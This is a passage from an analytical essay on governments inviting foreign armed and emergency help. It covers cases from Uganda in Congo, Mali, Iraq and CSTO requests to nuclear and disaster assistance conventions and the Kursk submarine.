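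A state is responsible for what its troops do, wherever they are. The ICJ found credible evidence that Ugandan soldiers had killed and tortured civilians, destroyed villages and trained child soldiers. It also found that officers, some very senior, had taken part in looting Congo's natural resources. Uganda was responsible even where its soldiers had disobeyed instructions or exceeded their authority. A valid invitation would not have excused any of this. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in reparations, more than 23 years after the August 1998 offensive.

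The helper's responsibility for the host's abuses is harder to establish. If a foreign air force gives the host the coordinates of insurgent camps and the host's pilots use them to bomb villages, the host remains responsible for the bombing. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible for its aid if it knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful and the act would have been wrongful had it done it itself.

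Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the helper must also have intended to facilitate the wrongful act and must actually have contributed to it. Critics think the intent requirement lets helpers escape responsibility too easily, since a helper can nearly always say that it wanted to defeat the insurgents and regretted any wrongful acts. That claim becomes less believable with each report of a bombed village if the helper keeps supplying coordinates.

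Article 3 of the Institut's resolution applies at an earlier stage. It prohibits help that violates generally accepted human rights standards, without requiring proof that the helper meant to facilitate an abuse. The resolution does not cover civil wars, but in those the Geneva Conventions require states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. A prudent helper therefore needs a way to find out how the host uses its aid and a right to suspend it.

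### Mali and Iraq

In Mali, the helper's task expanded, with the host's agreement. The French operation began in January 2013 as an emergency response to armed groups advancing from the north, and within weeks French and Malian troops had retaken Gao and Timbuktu. In August 2014 France replaced it with Barkhane, a counter-terrorism operation across Mali, Burkina Faso, Chad, Mauritania and Niger. Barkhane had more than 5,000 troops by 2020.

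Uganda had expanded its operations without Congo's consent, whereas France signed a defence treaty with Mali in July 2014 and had the agreement of the other Sahel governments. Still, what the troops were doing had less and less to do with the original request. It is much harder to tell when a regional campaign against terrorism has succeeded than when an advance has been stopped.

Malian officers seized power in August 2020 and again in May 2021, and relations with France collapsed. On 17 February 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced that French troops would leave Mali over four to six months. The next day the military government demanded that they leave without delay, but Macron refused to endanger the soldiers by rushing. Mali denounced its defence agreements with France in May, and the last French troops left on 15 August. France had called the military government illegitimate, but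 it did not claim that the ousted elected president's consent entitled it to stay. The six-month departure is a plausible example of the reasonable period in Graham's manual.

Iraq's consent to foreign strikes on the Islamic State was limited from the start. In September 2014 its government told the Security Council that it had asked the United States to lead strikes on the group's sites, with Iraq's express consent and due regard for its sovereignty. That consent could not cover Syria, where the group also held territory. Bannelier-Christakis (2016), in *Military Interventions against ISIL in Iraq, Syria and Libya*, rejects invitation as a basis for the coalition's strikes there. She thinks a controversial theory of passive Syrian consent could be stretched to cover some of them, but only until September 2015, when Syria denounced the strikes as a flagrant violation of its sovereignty.

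The more serious dispute began on 3 January 2020, when an American drone strike at Baghdad airport killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, a leader of Iraq's state-backed militias. The United States said it had acted in self-defence. Iraq's prime minister said the strike breached the conditions on which American troops were in the country. Two days later, in a session that most Kurdish and Sunni members boycotted, parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling on the government to cancel its request for help from the coalition.

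The prime minister, who had resigned and was serving as a caretaker, then asked Washington to send a delegation to arrange a withdrawal. The State Department refused to discuss one, and President Donald Trump threatened sanctions if Iraq forced the troops out on unfriendly terms. That threat is hard to reconcile with the Institut's rule against coercing the host. But it is also doubtful that Iraq ever clearly withdrew its consent, because parliament had addressed its own government, which asked for talks and did not set a date.

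Iraq and the United States instead narrowed the mission, agreeing that American troops would have no combat role after 2021, though about 2,500 stayed to train and advise. Obregón Fernández dates the coalition's invited action in Iraq from 2014 to 2021, while the International Law Association still listed it as ongoing in 2022. Changing the mission's name and tasks had evidently left it unclear whether the mission was over. In September 2024 the governments announced that the coalition's military mission in Iraq would end within a year, though support for operations in Syria would continue from Iraqi soil until September 2026.

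### Terms that make the limits enforceable

The agreement should state in writing whom the helper may act against, where and by what means. An outsider should be able to tell from a map and a report of an operation whether the host had allowed it. Congo's permission to Uganda was so informal that the International Court of Justice had to reconstruct it from pleadings, troop movements and the absence of protest.

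If the agreement has an expiry date, the helper must ask for more time, so the host doesn't have to ask it to leave. Under the Institut de Droit International's resolution, help may not continue past the agreed time without further agreement. Short renewals would also have made France and Mali restate the purpose of the help as it changed. But an opponent may wait for the date to pass, so the host needs a quick way to extend it.

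The host should name the authority that directs the help and say which operations need its approval. The helper can keep command of its own people, but it should not decide alone on a strike like the one at Baghdad airport, except perhaps when its troops are under immediate attack.

The helper should tell the host where it operated and whom it harmed, and the host should tell the helper how it used any weapons or intelligence the helper supplied. The helper would then have a poor defence under Article 16 if it claimed not to know what the host had done with them. Any notice of the request sent to the UN Secretary-General should include the terms, so that other states can read them.

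Finally, the agreement should say who may end the help, how they must give notice, how long the helper has to leave, and what its troops may do in the meantime. It should also let the helper suspend aid if the host commits abuses. These terms can't force out an army that refuses to go, but a dated notice from a named authority would have avoided the argument before the Court over what Kabila meant on 28 July 1998. It would also have made clear in 2020 whether Iraq was ending the mission or only debating it.

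## What happened when governments asked allies for armed help?

Even a valid request with well-drafted limits fails if no ally answers it. The best comparison comes from the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states, where several members have asked for help under the same treaty and received different answers. Kazakhstan asked on 5 January 2022, and troops began flying in the next day. Kyrgyzstan asked in 2010 and Armenia in 2021 and 2022, but neither received troops.

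A master's thesis by Barbosa (2024) counts four requests for military assistance, including one from Tajikistan in 2021, and finds that the alliance granted only Kazakhstan's. Counting two more failed appeals, from Kyrgyzstan's president in April 2010 and from Armenia during its 2020 war, the alliance granted one request in six.

### A request followed by a vote

The original Collective Security Treaty of 1992 did not mention a request for help. Its text, which the UN published as *Treaty on collective security* (1995), obliged members to help any member that suffered aggression "by any state or a group of states". In August 2010, two months after the alliance failed to act in Kyrgyzstan, its members agreed to amend the charter, according to Trenin's *CSTO* (2010). In December they also signed a protocol amending the treaty.

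The CSTO's amended *Collective Security Treaty* (2012) changed Article 4 in two ways. Members must now help "at request" of the victim, and aggression now means an armed attack that threatens a member's safety, stability, territorial integrity and sovereignty, whoever carries it out. The new definition probably mattered more, because it let the alliance treat an attack by an armed group as aggression.

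Under Article 4, the other members "shall immediately provide" the necessary help, including military help, but under Article 6 the heads of the member states decide whether to use force. A government must therefore make a fresh request and then win over the other leaders. Article 2 is a weaker route, which obliges members to consult when one of them faces a threat and to work out measures to help.

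| Request | Basis | What the government wanted | What it got | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan, 11 June 2010 | Appeal to Russia, which the CSTO then considered | Troops to stop ethnic violence | Security advisers | The conflict was internal |
| Armenia, 14 May 2021 | Article 2 | Consultations about an Azerbaijani incursion | Talks among ministers and officials | It was a border incident |
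| Kazakhstan, 5 January 2022 | Article 4 | Troops against what it called foreign-trained gangs | About 2,000 troops within five days | Its security and sovereignty were under threat, partly from abroad |
| Armenia, 13 September 2022 | Article 4 | Military support to make Azerbaijani forces withdraw | A mission to assess the situation | The dispute needed a political solution |

### Kyrgyzstan, 2010

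In the spring of 2010, President Kurmanbek Bakiyev asked the alliance for help against violent protests. He got none and had to flee, according to the Belfer Center's *Russian-led alliance risks losing credibility*. The interim government that replaced him was about two months old when fighting broke out between Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in the southern city of Osh early on 11 June. Its leader, Roza Otunbayeva, appealed to Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, by telephone and letter that day. She also telephoned Prime Minister Vladimir Putin and called Medvedev again on 13 June, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Will Russia be Cast as "Peacekeeper" in Kyrgyzstan?*.

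The affected government had noticed the incident and asked for help within a day, so the process failed at the next step, when Russia had to decide whether to help. Medvedev's spokeswoman replied that the conflict was internal and that Russia did not yet see the conditions for taking part, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

On 14 June security chiefs from the member states met in Moscow. Azatutyun, an Armenian news service, reported that they proposed sending helicopters, equipment and possibly troops. Their public statement, which Russia's UN ambassador circulated in *Letter dated 25 June 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (Churkin, 2010), did not mention troops. It called the interim government's efforts insufficient and urged the government to do more.

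Fedynsky's *Kyrgyzstan Seeks, But is Denied Outside Military Help* (2010) reports that by 15 June Otunbayeva had accepted that no soldiers would come. Her government then asked only for Russian troops to guard strategic facilities, and on 18 June the Russian defence ministry said it had not decided. The alliance's head promised security advisers to help plan operations and track down the organisers of the violence, according to Military Periscope's *CSTO To Send Security Advisers, No Peacekeepers* (2010). On 24 June Medvedev said Russia had never planned to send peacekeepers, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia has no plans to send peacekeepers to Kyrgyzstan* (2010).

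The Kyrgyz authorities eventually restored some order themselves. By then, more than 300 people had died by official estimates, and close to 1,000 by unofficial ones. The fighting had displaced over 400,000.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Crisis in Eurasia* attributes the refusal to law, the difficulty of the mission and its cost. The alliance's rules did not clearly allow intervention in an internal conflict, and a request for foreign troops needed parliament's support, which a provisional government could not easily obtain. Peacekeepers would have had to spread out over a large area, and if a Russian soldier had shot a Kyrgyz or an Uzbek, one community would have accused Russia of taking sides. Nobody could say how long the troops would have to stay.

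These were serious reasons, but the legal one was probably not decisive. Even the original Article 2 let members consult and take measures against a threat to one member's security. Russia could also move soldiers into Kyrgyzstan quickly when it wanted to, as it did during the crisis when it sent a reinforced battalion to protect personnel at the alliance's base in Kant.

Russia also had political reasons to hesitate. According to OSW (2010), a Polish research centre, the Russian government was wary of being dragged into a long and bloody conflict. OSW also says that Moscow's relations with Otunbayeva had cooled, apparently because Kyrgyzstan had extended the lease of an American air base. A Russian magazine, The New Times, alleged that Moscow had offered troops if Kyrgyzstan cancelled a constitutional referendum and kept presidential rule. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, CSTO, SCO Struggle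 to Settle Kyrgyz Unrest* repeats this only as a press claim. If the allegation is true, Otunbayeva could have had Russian troops but would not accept the conditions.

### Kazakhstan, January 2022

Protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan in the first days of 2022 and turned violent, especially in Almaty, the largest city. According to PISM's *The CSTO Operation in Kazakhstan*, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for help under Article 4 on 5 January. He described an invasion by gangs trained abroad (CSTO, 2022), which fit the wider definition of aggression that the members had adopted after the events in Kyrgyzstan.

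Nikol Pashinyan, the Armenian prime minister, then chaired the alliance's council. On 6 January he announced that it would send peacekeepers to Kazakhstan for a limited period, citing Article 4 and threats caused in part by "external interference" (Prime Minister of Armenia, *CSTO to send collective peacekeeping forces to Kazakhstan*, 2022). The first contingents flew that day. The deployment was complete by the end of 9 January, with 2,030 personnel and 250 pieces of equipment, according to speeches published by the CSTO (2022). New Eastern Europe's *CSTO shows its true colours* (2022) puts the number at roughly 2,500 troops. All five other members contributed.

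The troops only guarded airports, military depots and other important sites, while Kazakhstan's own forces did the policing and fighting. This division freed Kazakh units for Almaty and made it less likely that a foreign soldier would shoot a Kazakh citizen. Putin said the troops would stay only as long as Tokayev wanted them. Tokayev asked for the mission to end from 13 January, and the last troops left by 19 January, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Led Peacekeeping Force Completes Pullout From Unrest-Hit Kazakhstan* (2022). France's operations in Mali, by contrast, lasted more than nine years.

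More than 200 people died in the unrest, and it is hard to say how much the troops helped. Tokayev claimed that militants gave up a plan to seize his residence once they learned that three transport planes had landed in the capital. He had good reason to praise the troops, and nobody outside his government could easily check his claim. The alliance's support may also have discouraged wavering officials and officers from deserting him, even if the troops themselves did little.

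The claim of aggression from abroad was also weak when the alliance acted on it. Four days after the decision, Tokayev was still promising to present more evidence. Even Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, who strongly supported the operation, told the other leaders that outside causes were less visible in Kazakhstan than they had been in his own country's unrest. Putin spoke more frankly about what worried him, saying the alliance would not allow "so-called color revolutions", meaning popular uprisings that Russia blames on foreign powers. Several of the other leaders had reason to fear such uprisings at home.

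### Armenia, 2020 to 2022

Armenia first appealed for help during its 2020 war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia and the alliance replied that nobody had attacked Armenia itself, because the fighting was on territory internationally recognised as Azerbaijan's. That seems a fair reading of the treaty. *A paper tiger in the Caucasus* reports the reply, and its publisher, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, is hostile to Russia.

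The alliance's next reply was harder to defend. After a border incident on 12 May 2021, Armenia asked for consultations under Article 2, according to the Armenian Foreign Ministry's *Phone conversation of Acting Minister of Foreign Affairs Ara Aivazian* (2021). The alliance's secretary general, Stanislav Zas, consulted ministers and security officials, but the members did not form a monitoring group, according to commonspace.eu's *CSTO head says Armenian-Azerbaijani border situation does not fall under provisions*. In July Zas told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that this was a border incident without shooting or casualties, which did not count as aggression. Pashinyan later complained that he had also been told the border was not demarcated, and he asked where, in that case, the red line was that the alliance had promised to defend.

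Shortly after midnight on 13 September 2022, Azerbaijani forces attacked Armenia with artillery, rockets and drones. An Armenian government report, summarised in Armenpress' *Armenian government sees need to clarify CSTO area of responsibility*, says the attack killed 222 soldiers and three civilians, and that Azerbaijan occupied 150 square kilometres of Armenian territory in its 2021 and 2022 attacks.

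Armenia then invoked Article 4. According to Armenpress' *Armenia asked CSTO for military support to restore territorial integrity*, it asked for support, including military support, to restore its territorial integrity and make Azerbaijani forces withdraw. The request covered land that Armenia said it had lost in May 2021.

The council met by video the same day. The leaders agreed to send Zas and the head of the joint staff to assess the situation and report back in the autumn, according to the CSTO. Tokayev, whom the alliance had helped eight months earlier, urged the others to rule out force, according to Armenpress' *Kazakhstan's President urges to refuse to settle Armenia-Azerbaijan border tension* (2022). On 15 September the head of the joint staff told reporters that the alliance would not consider military action. Armenia and Azerbaijan had agreed to a ceasefire by then, which made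 it easier to refuse.

In late October the leaders met again and proposed changes to draft decisions on helping Armenia. Putin told them that Russia had ties with both Armenia and Azerbaijan and could not ignore either, as quoted in JAMnews' *CSTO decides to take steps to help Armenia*. In November the alliance offered a declaration and a document on joint assistance, but Armenia declined to sign them because neither contained a clear verdict on the attack or a plan for recovering the territory. Pashinyan said at the November meeting that the lack of response had done "grave harm" to the alliance's image, and contrasted it with the quick decision on Kazakhstan, according to Euronews (2022).

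Armenia meanwhile got help from the European Union, whose observers began work on the Armenian side of the border on 17 October. A larger EU mission with a two-year term followed in 2023. The observers could not retake territory, but this was more help than the alliance had supplied.

### What decided the result

Armenia received no troops in September 2022, although another state's army had attacked its recognised territory and nobody disputed the government's right to ask. Kazakhstan had received troops with a much weaker claim to be a victim of aggression, so the wording of the treaty doesn't explain the results. Differences in procedure don't explain them either, because in both cases the leaders responded within about a day and Armenia held the chair.

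The interests of the assisting parties explain more. In Kazakhstan, they faced little risk in protecting a friendly government from the kind of uprising several of them feared. In Armenia, they would have had to confront the army of Azerbaijan, which had good relations with some of them, while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. In Kyrgyzstan, Russia would have taken on an open-ended policing job for a government it did not fully trust.

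However, the requests also differed in size. Even an impartial ally would more readily agree to guard airports for two weeks than to drive out an army. Article 4 also changed in December 2010, so Kazakhstan could rely on a wider definition of aggression than Kyrgyzstan could. There are too few cases, with one dominant helper, to separate these influences precisely, but none of them depends on how badly the affected party needed help.

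The request still mattered. The council cited Tokayev's appeal as the basis for its decision, and when critics spoke of occupation, Lukashenko replied that the troops had not gone there of their own accord. Under the amended Article 4, members have no duty to send help until the victim asks. But the need for a request restrains only states that want to act under the treaty. Russia sent troops into Georgia in 2008 against the Georgian government's wishes, and justified this partly by saying it had to prevent genocide.

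### The Solomon Islands: the same helper changes its mind

Australia first refused to help the Solomon Islands and later agreed, which shows how much a helper's own outlook can matter. In 2000, during fighting between militias from two of the islands, Prime Minister Bartholomew Ulufa'alu asked for a small contingent of Australian police, but Australia declined. That June, militiamen captured him and forced him out of office. As late as January 2003, the Australian foreign minister publicly dismissed sending troops as folly.

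In July 2003 Australia led more than 2,000 soldiers, police and officials into the Solomon Islands. Prime Minister Allan Kemakeza had renewed his request for help in April, but the country had been in serious trouble for years. The larger change was in Australia, where the attacks of September 2001 and the Bali bombing of October 2002 had made a collapsing state nearby look like a security threat. The Solomon Islands parliament passed a law defining the mission's powers before it landed, and other Pacific states joined. The mission stayed until June 2017 because it set out to rebuild the police, the courts and the public finances as well as restore order.

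Australia and Solomon Islands signed a security treaty as the Australian-led mission there ended. It lets Australia send police, soldiers and civilians at short notice if both governments agree, and it settles in advance the legal status of the people sent. When riots broke out in the capital, Honiara, on 24 November 2021, Prime Minister Manasseh Sogavare asked for help, and the first Australian police arrived the next day. The treaty still required a fresh request, but the governments had already done much of the work that usually follows one. Critics complained that the police were protecting an unpopular prime minister, although Australia said it was not taking sides.

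### France in 2015 and Benin in 2025

France was the first country to use Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, in November 2015, after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The clause obliges other member states to give "aid and assistance by all the means in their power" to a member that suffers armed aggression on its territory. It doesn't mention a request, but because it doesn't say what each state must do, in practice nothing could begin until France said what it wanted.

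The other governments declared their support unanimously on 17 November, and France then negotiated with each of them separately, mostly seeking relief for its forces abroad. Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the campaign against the Islamic State, under a mandate for up to 1,200 soldiers, and offered more troops for the UN mission in Mali. Britain extended its air strikes from Iraq to Syria in December, but the British government had wanted to do this for some time and used self-defence as its legal ground, so the French request may have changed little. The clause is easy to honour because it lets each government choose what to contribute, so the unanimous reply is weak evidence that it would produce help that governments did not want to give.

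Benin received help even faster. On 7 December 2025, soldiers appeared on state television and announced they had removed President Patrice Talon. According to Nigeria's presidency, Benin's government asked that day first for air support and then for ground troops, on the condition that Benin's command approve the troops' missions. Nigerian jets struck the plotters' positions within hours, and Talon was back on television that evening. ECOWAS also ordered troops from several members into Benin, as it had in The Gambia in 2017, and France supplied surveillance and logistical help.

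Talon could ask for help because the plotters had not captured him and part of the army remained loyal. Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, was already a prisoner when ECOWAS threatened to restore him by force in 2023, and ECOWAS did not carry out the threat. Nigeria also had an interest in preventing another coup next door. A request trigger works best when the legitimate authority can still communicate, the task is small and a strong neighbour wants that authority to survive.

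### How often do allies keep their promises?

A few well-known crises are a poor basis for estimating how reliable allies are. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) examined alliances in wars from 1816 to 1944. Earlier work had found that allies fought on the same side only about a quarter of the time. Leeds and her colleagues instead judged each state by what its treaty required. If a pact promised help only against an unprovoked attack, for instance, a state did not break it by staying out of a war that its partner had started. By this measure, states kept their promises in about 75 percent of cases.

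Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* and found a much lower rate of fulfilment, about 50 percent. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 and only 22 percent afterwards. Over the whole period, states kept defence pacts, the closest equivalent of Article 4, about 41 percent of the time. They kept promises of neutrality far more often, presumably because staying out of a war is easier than joining one.

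Neither study measured how often allies answer a request. An ally could break its promise without anyone asking it for help, and a promise of neutrality does not require help. The data also cover only wars between states, so they would include an attack like the one on Armenia but leave out riots, coups and most of the crises described above. The figures are useful mainly as a warning that even a binding written duty often fails to produce help.

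The figures may also make alliances look less reliable than they are. An aggressor that expects the allies to fight is less likely to attack, so the most reliable alliances are seldom tested. The wars that do happen therefore overrepresent cases in which the aggressor correctly expected the allies not to fight. This could account for part of the low rate after 1945.

Even when allies send help, it may not change the outcome. In *The Conditional Impact of Military Intervention on Internal Armed Conflict Outcomes* (2015), Patricia Sullivan and Johannes Karreth studied internal armed conflicts since the Second World War. They found that direct military support improved a government's chances of victory only if the rebels' conventional fighting capacity matched or exceeded the state's. Most governments already have more soldiers and heavier weapons than the rebels they face. If they are still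 losing, it is usually because they can't find the rebels or win the population's cooperation, and foreign firepower does little to solve either problem.

This reasoning would explain why the French operation in Mali succeeded quickly in 2013, when armed groups were taking towns and an army could fight them in the open, but later struggled against scattered insurgents. A finding about civil wars hardly applies to Kazakhstan and Benin, where the crises ended within days and had little in common with a long insurgency.

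### The selection problem

Governments ask for armed help when they are in serious trouble, and this makes the help look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 governments face rebellions. Fifty are in mild trouble and have an 80 percent chance of surviving without help. The other fifty are in serious trouble, and outside help would raise their chance of survival from 20 to 40 percent. If only the second group asks, and allies grant every request, 40 percent of the governments that received help survive, compared with 80 percent of those that did not. Help appears to halve the chance of survival, even though it doubled that chance for the governments that received it.

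Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing governments that were in similar trouble beforehand. But a president often knows things no dataset records, such as whether the garrison in the capital is about to change sides. The same problem affects comparisons of peacekeeping with and without the host's consent.

Governments also tend to ask when they expect allies to agree, which makes allies look more willing than they are. In another hypothetical example, an ally would agree in 90 percent of one set of 20 crises and in 10 percent of another set of 80. If governments ask only in the first set, they get help in 18 of 20 cases. If they asked in all 100, they would get it in 26. A government can usually find out by telephone whether an ally would agree, and a refusal given that way may never become public. Tokayev spoke to Putin and Lukashenko by telephone before the troops flew in.

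The refusals show that this filter is far from perfect. Otunbayeva was probably desperate enough to ask however likely a refusal was. Pashinyan had a further motive in September 2022. He told parliament that his government was putting on record its political goal of an Azerbaijani withdrawal. A formal request can embarrass an unreliable ally or prepare the public for a change of partners, so a government may gain from asking even when it expects a refusal.

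The helpers' choices can create the opposite bias. If they agree mainly to easy missions, as they arguably did in Kazakhstan, help will seem more effective than it would be in the cases they refused. Researchers would learn most from comparing crises of similar difficulty in which an ally agreed or refused for reasons unrelated to the crisis, such as a war elsewhere that tied down its army. The Solomon Islands come fairly close, because Australia's willingness to help changed more between 2000 and 2003 than the request did. But conditions in the country had also worsened by 2003, and Australia was preparing a much larger mission than the one it had refused to send.

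## How have nuclear and disaster assistance agreements worked, and why do some victims ask late?

Radiation doctors and firefighting planes threaten a government less than foreign soldiers do, and sending them rarely means taking sides. As one would expect, governments mostly ask for them more readily. Governments and international bodies have used the EU's disaster system more than 830 times since 2001. But some governments, for different reasons, have asked late or kept helpers out while their people were in danger.

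### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Sweden found out two days later, when radiation alarms went off at its Forsmark nuclear plant, and the Soviet government made its first brief announcement that evening. By then the fallout had crossed several borders, and other governments had lost two days in which they could have told farmers to keep cattle indoors. Experts drafted two treaties in Vienna that summer, one on notification and one on assistance, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted both on 26 September.

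The Early Notification Convention requires states to report accidents at reactors, fuel plants and similar sites if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and if it may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where, and keep supplying information that helps them protect people. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report those too.

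The weak point is that the state with the accident judges whether the release is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. European researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant, but Russia denied having had an accident. The amounts in Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia may have had no duty to report the release. Still, other governments had to work out from air filters where the cloud had come from, much as Sweden had in 1986.

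### A request for help from Lia

A 2001 accident in Georgia illustrates how the assistance convention works. On 2 December, three men from the village of Lia, in the west of the country, were gathering firewood when they found two hot containers in the forest, with the snow melted around them. The containers held strontium-90 from Soviet generators that had powered remote radio equipment. The men used them to keep warm overnight and were vomiting within hours. A local doctor did not suspect radiation, and about three weeks passed before doctors in Tbilisi, the capital, recognised what was wrong.

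Around the turn of the year Georgia asked the IAEA for help, and specialists arrived in early January. The IAEA may answer a request from any of its member states, including one that has not joined the convention. Georgia needed treatment for the men's burns and advice on recovering the sources from a snowbound forest. A government that knows less about its situation can ask the IAEA for resources to make an initial assessment, and then decide what else to request.

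The convention also lets a state ask other states to treat patients in their territory, and the treating state then coordinates the care. Hospitals in Paris and Moscow took the two worst-injured men, one of whom died in May 2004. Such care is expensive because a patient with a severe radiation burn may need skin grafts for more than a year.

Georgia directed the recovery itself. Its crews removed the sources in early February 2002 with advice from foreign experts, working in shifts of less than a minute to limit their exposure.

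The rest of the convention deals mainly with practical and legal obstacles. The host must provide local facilities and protect the helpers and their equipment. It must also exempt them from taxes and give them immunity from arrest for what they do on duty. The helpers still own their instruments, and the host must arrange decontamination, as far as it can, before returning them. Other member states must try to ease the helpers' transit. The helpers must obey local law and stay out of domestic politics.

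If a foreign specialist had spilled radioactive material on a road near Lia, Georgia would normally have had to handle the villagers' claims itself. A state can opt out of this rule entirely or only for gross negligence. Disputes that negotiation does not settle within a year can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless a state has opted out of that too. A state must give a year's notice to leave the convention. Ending the help in an orderly way might have meant finding a doctor in Georgia to take over a patient's care.

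Most of the delay in Lia came before the request, when nobody knew there had been a radiation accident. Once Georgia asked for help, it had experts within days. It had little reason to hide the accident, since the radioactive sources were left over from the Soviet Union. The case is good evidence that the arrangements work for a willing government with a small, contained problem.

### How often do states ask for nuclear help?

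Requests for nuclear help are rare compared with requests after floods and fires. Brazil asked in 1987, after scrap dealers in Goiânia opened a radiotherapy source. Panama asked in 2001, after a hospital gave cancer patients overdoses, and Peru asked in 2012, after an industrial source injured workers. None of these accidents involved a power plant. After the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011, Japan invited IAEA experts but got most of its foreign help directly from other governments, chiefly the United States. The convention has therefore hardly been tested on reactor accidents, the kind that prompted it.

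According to the IAEA, its member states decided in 2000 to set up what is now the Response and Assistance Network (RANET) to make the convention usable. Participating countries register what they could send, such as teams that measure radiation or doctors who treat its effects. A government that needs help contacts the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre. According to the IAEA leaflet *RANET*, the cause of the emergency does not matter, so a government can ask before it knows whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

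The IAEA reports that more than 40 countries have registered with the network, fewer than half of the convention's members. The convention's drafters had a single accident in mind, but the network has also coordinated equipment for Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine's government, which makes the requests, has strong reasons to publicise the danger to its reactors.

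### Two systems with dozens of requests a year

The EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which began in October 2001, pools help from the 27 EU members and ten other countries, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. Any country in the world, or the United Nations, can ask for help. The request goes to a coordination centre in Brussels that is open 24 hours a day. Governments then offer teams or equipment, and the requesting country accepts whatever fits its needs, so it consents both when it asks for help and when it chooses which offers to accept. The European Commission counts 64 activations in 2025, almost twice the average of about 34 a year since the mechanism started.

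Fires were one reason for the high number. More than a million hectares burned in the EU in 2025, and 11 countries made 18 requests for firefighting help, according to the European Commission. Euronews reported that Spain made its first-ever request for help with wildfires on 13 August, and two French water-bombing planes arrived the next day. Spain has a large firefighting fleet, so in most years it was probably reasonable not to ask. But by the time it did, fires had been burning for days, and the planes could have come earlier.

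Official figures for these activations count requests but leave out how long help took. Under EU standards for the teams that governments register, firefighting planes should be ready to leave within three hours of the requesting country accepting an offer, and a medium-sized urban search and rescue team should be at work in the affected country within 32 hours. The three hours exclude any delay before acceptance, so the planes could still meet the standard if a government hesitated for a week. After the earthquake in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, the government asked for help the same day, and Dutch and Romanian rescuers were on their way within hours. Even so, people trapped under rubble often die within a day or two, and neighbours dig out most of those who survive.

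Helpers can also run short of equipment. In 2017 the mechanism could not fill several requests for firefighting planes because the countries that owned them had fires of their own. The EU responded in 2019 by creating rescEU, a reserve of planes and other equipment that it pays for in full. The EU also contributes to the cost of other deployments, which gives governments one less reason to delay asking for help.

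Space agencies run the other high-volume system, the International Charter: Space and Major Disasters, which supplies satellite images and maps of disaster areas free of charge. Its users activated it 85 times in 52 countries in 2024, a record, according to the *24th Annual Report of the Charter*. The average since 2007 is 46 a year. The 1,000th activation was for an earthquake in Afghanistan and came on 3 November 2025, exactly 25 years after the system began work, according to *1,000 activations for the International Charter*.

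Asking for these images is unusually easy. The Canadian Space Agency's *A Global Response to Disasters* (2025) lists 98 authorised users from 87 countries, typically civil protection agencies that already know the procedure. Some international bodies can also activate the Charter, so the affected government doesn't have to ask. The UN's satellite centre made 22 requests in 2024, or about 26 percent of the total, according to *Global Reach*, another Charter publication. The affected country also doesn't have to issue visas or let foreigners into the disaster area to get the images.

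The Charter keeps an operator on duty at all hours, but a satellite can photograph a flood only when its orbit takes it overhead, and clouds block ordinary cameras. The first useful map may therefore take a day or more. The Charter also provides maps, not rescuers, so its high use is weak evidence of whether governments would admit rescue teams.

Both totals also omit every disaster in which nobody asked for help. The systems probably get so many requests because asking is easy, routine and free of blame.

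### Why has nobody used Article VII?

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, makes help much harder to get. Under Article VII, members must assist another member that asks, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has exposed that member to danger. No state has ever invoked the article, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*.

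A government that wants help must therefore claim that someone has violated the treaty. Supporting that claim may take months of laboratory work and intelligence, but the government needs vaccines and doctors within days. Any permanent member of the Council could also veto the finding, including one accused of the attack. Russia's use of a neighbouring provision, Article VI, shows how the Council might treat such a claim. In October 2022 Russia lodged the first complaint with the Council under that article, about biological laboratories in Ukraine, as UNODA records. The Council then voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour.

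Members have tried to soften the rule by agreeing at review conferences that they could send emergency help on request while the Council deliberates. In 2026 a working group adopted draft recommendations on Article VII, subject to governments' approval. Officials also tested the article in a tabletop exercise in Geneva in July, according to UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

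However, the lack of requests is weak evidence that the article would fail. Since 1975, no government has publicly established that another state attacked it with biological weapons, so the occasion may not have arisen. A government facing a suspicious outbreak can also ask for medical help elsewhere without accusing anybody. I suspect most would do that first, which would leave Article VII unused even after a real attack.

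### The Kursk

Two explosions sank the Russian submarine Kursk in the Barents Sea on the morning of 12 August 2000, during a naval exercise. The Northern Fleet declared an emergency about twelve hours later and found the wreck early the next day. The navy told the public on 14 August and gave the wrong date for the accident. Britain and Norway offered help, but Russia did not accept it until 16 August, after its own rescue craft had repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch. All 118 men aboard had died by the time Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August and found the compartment flooded.

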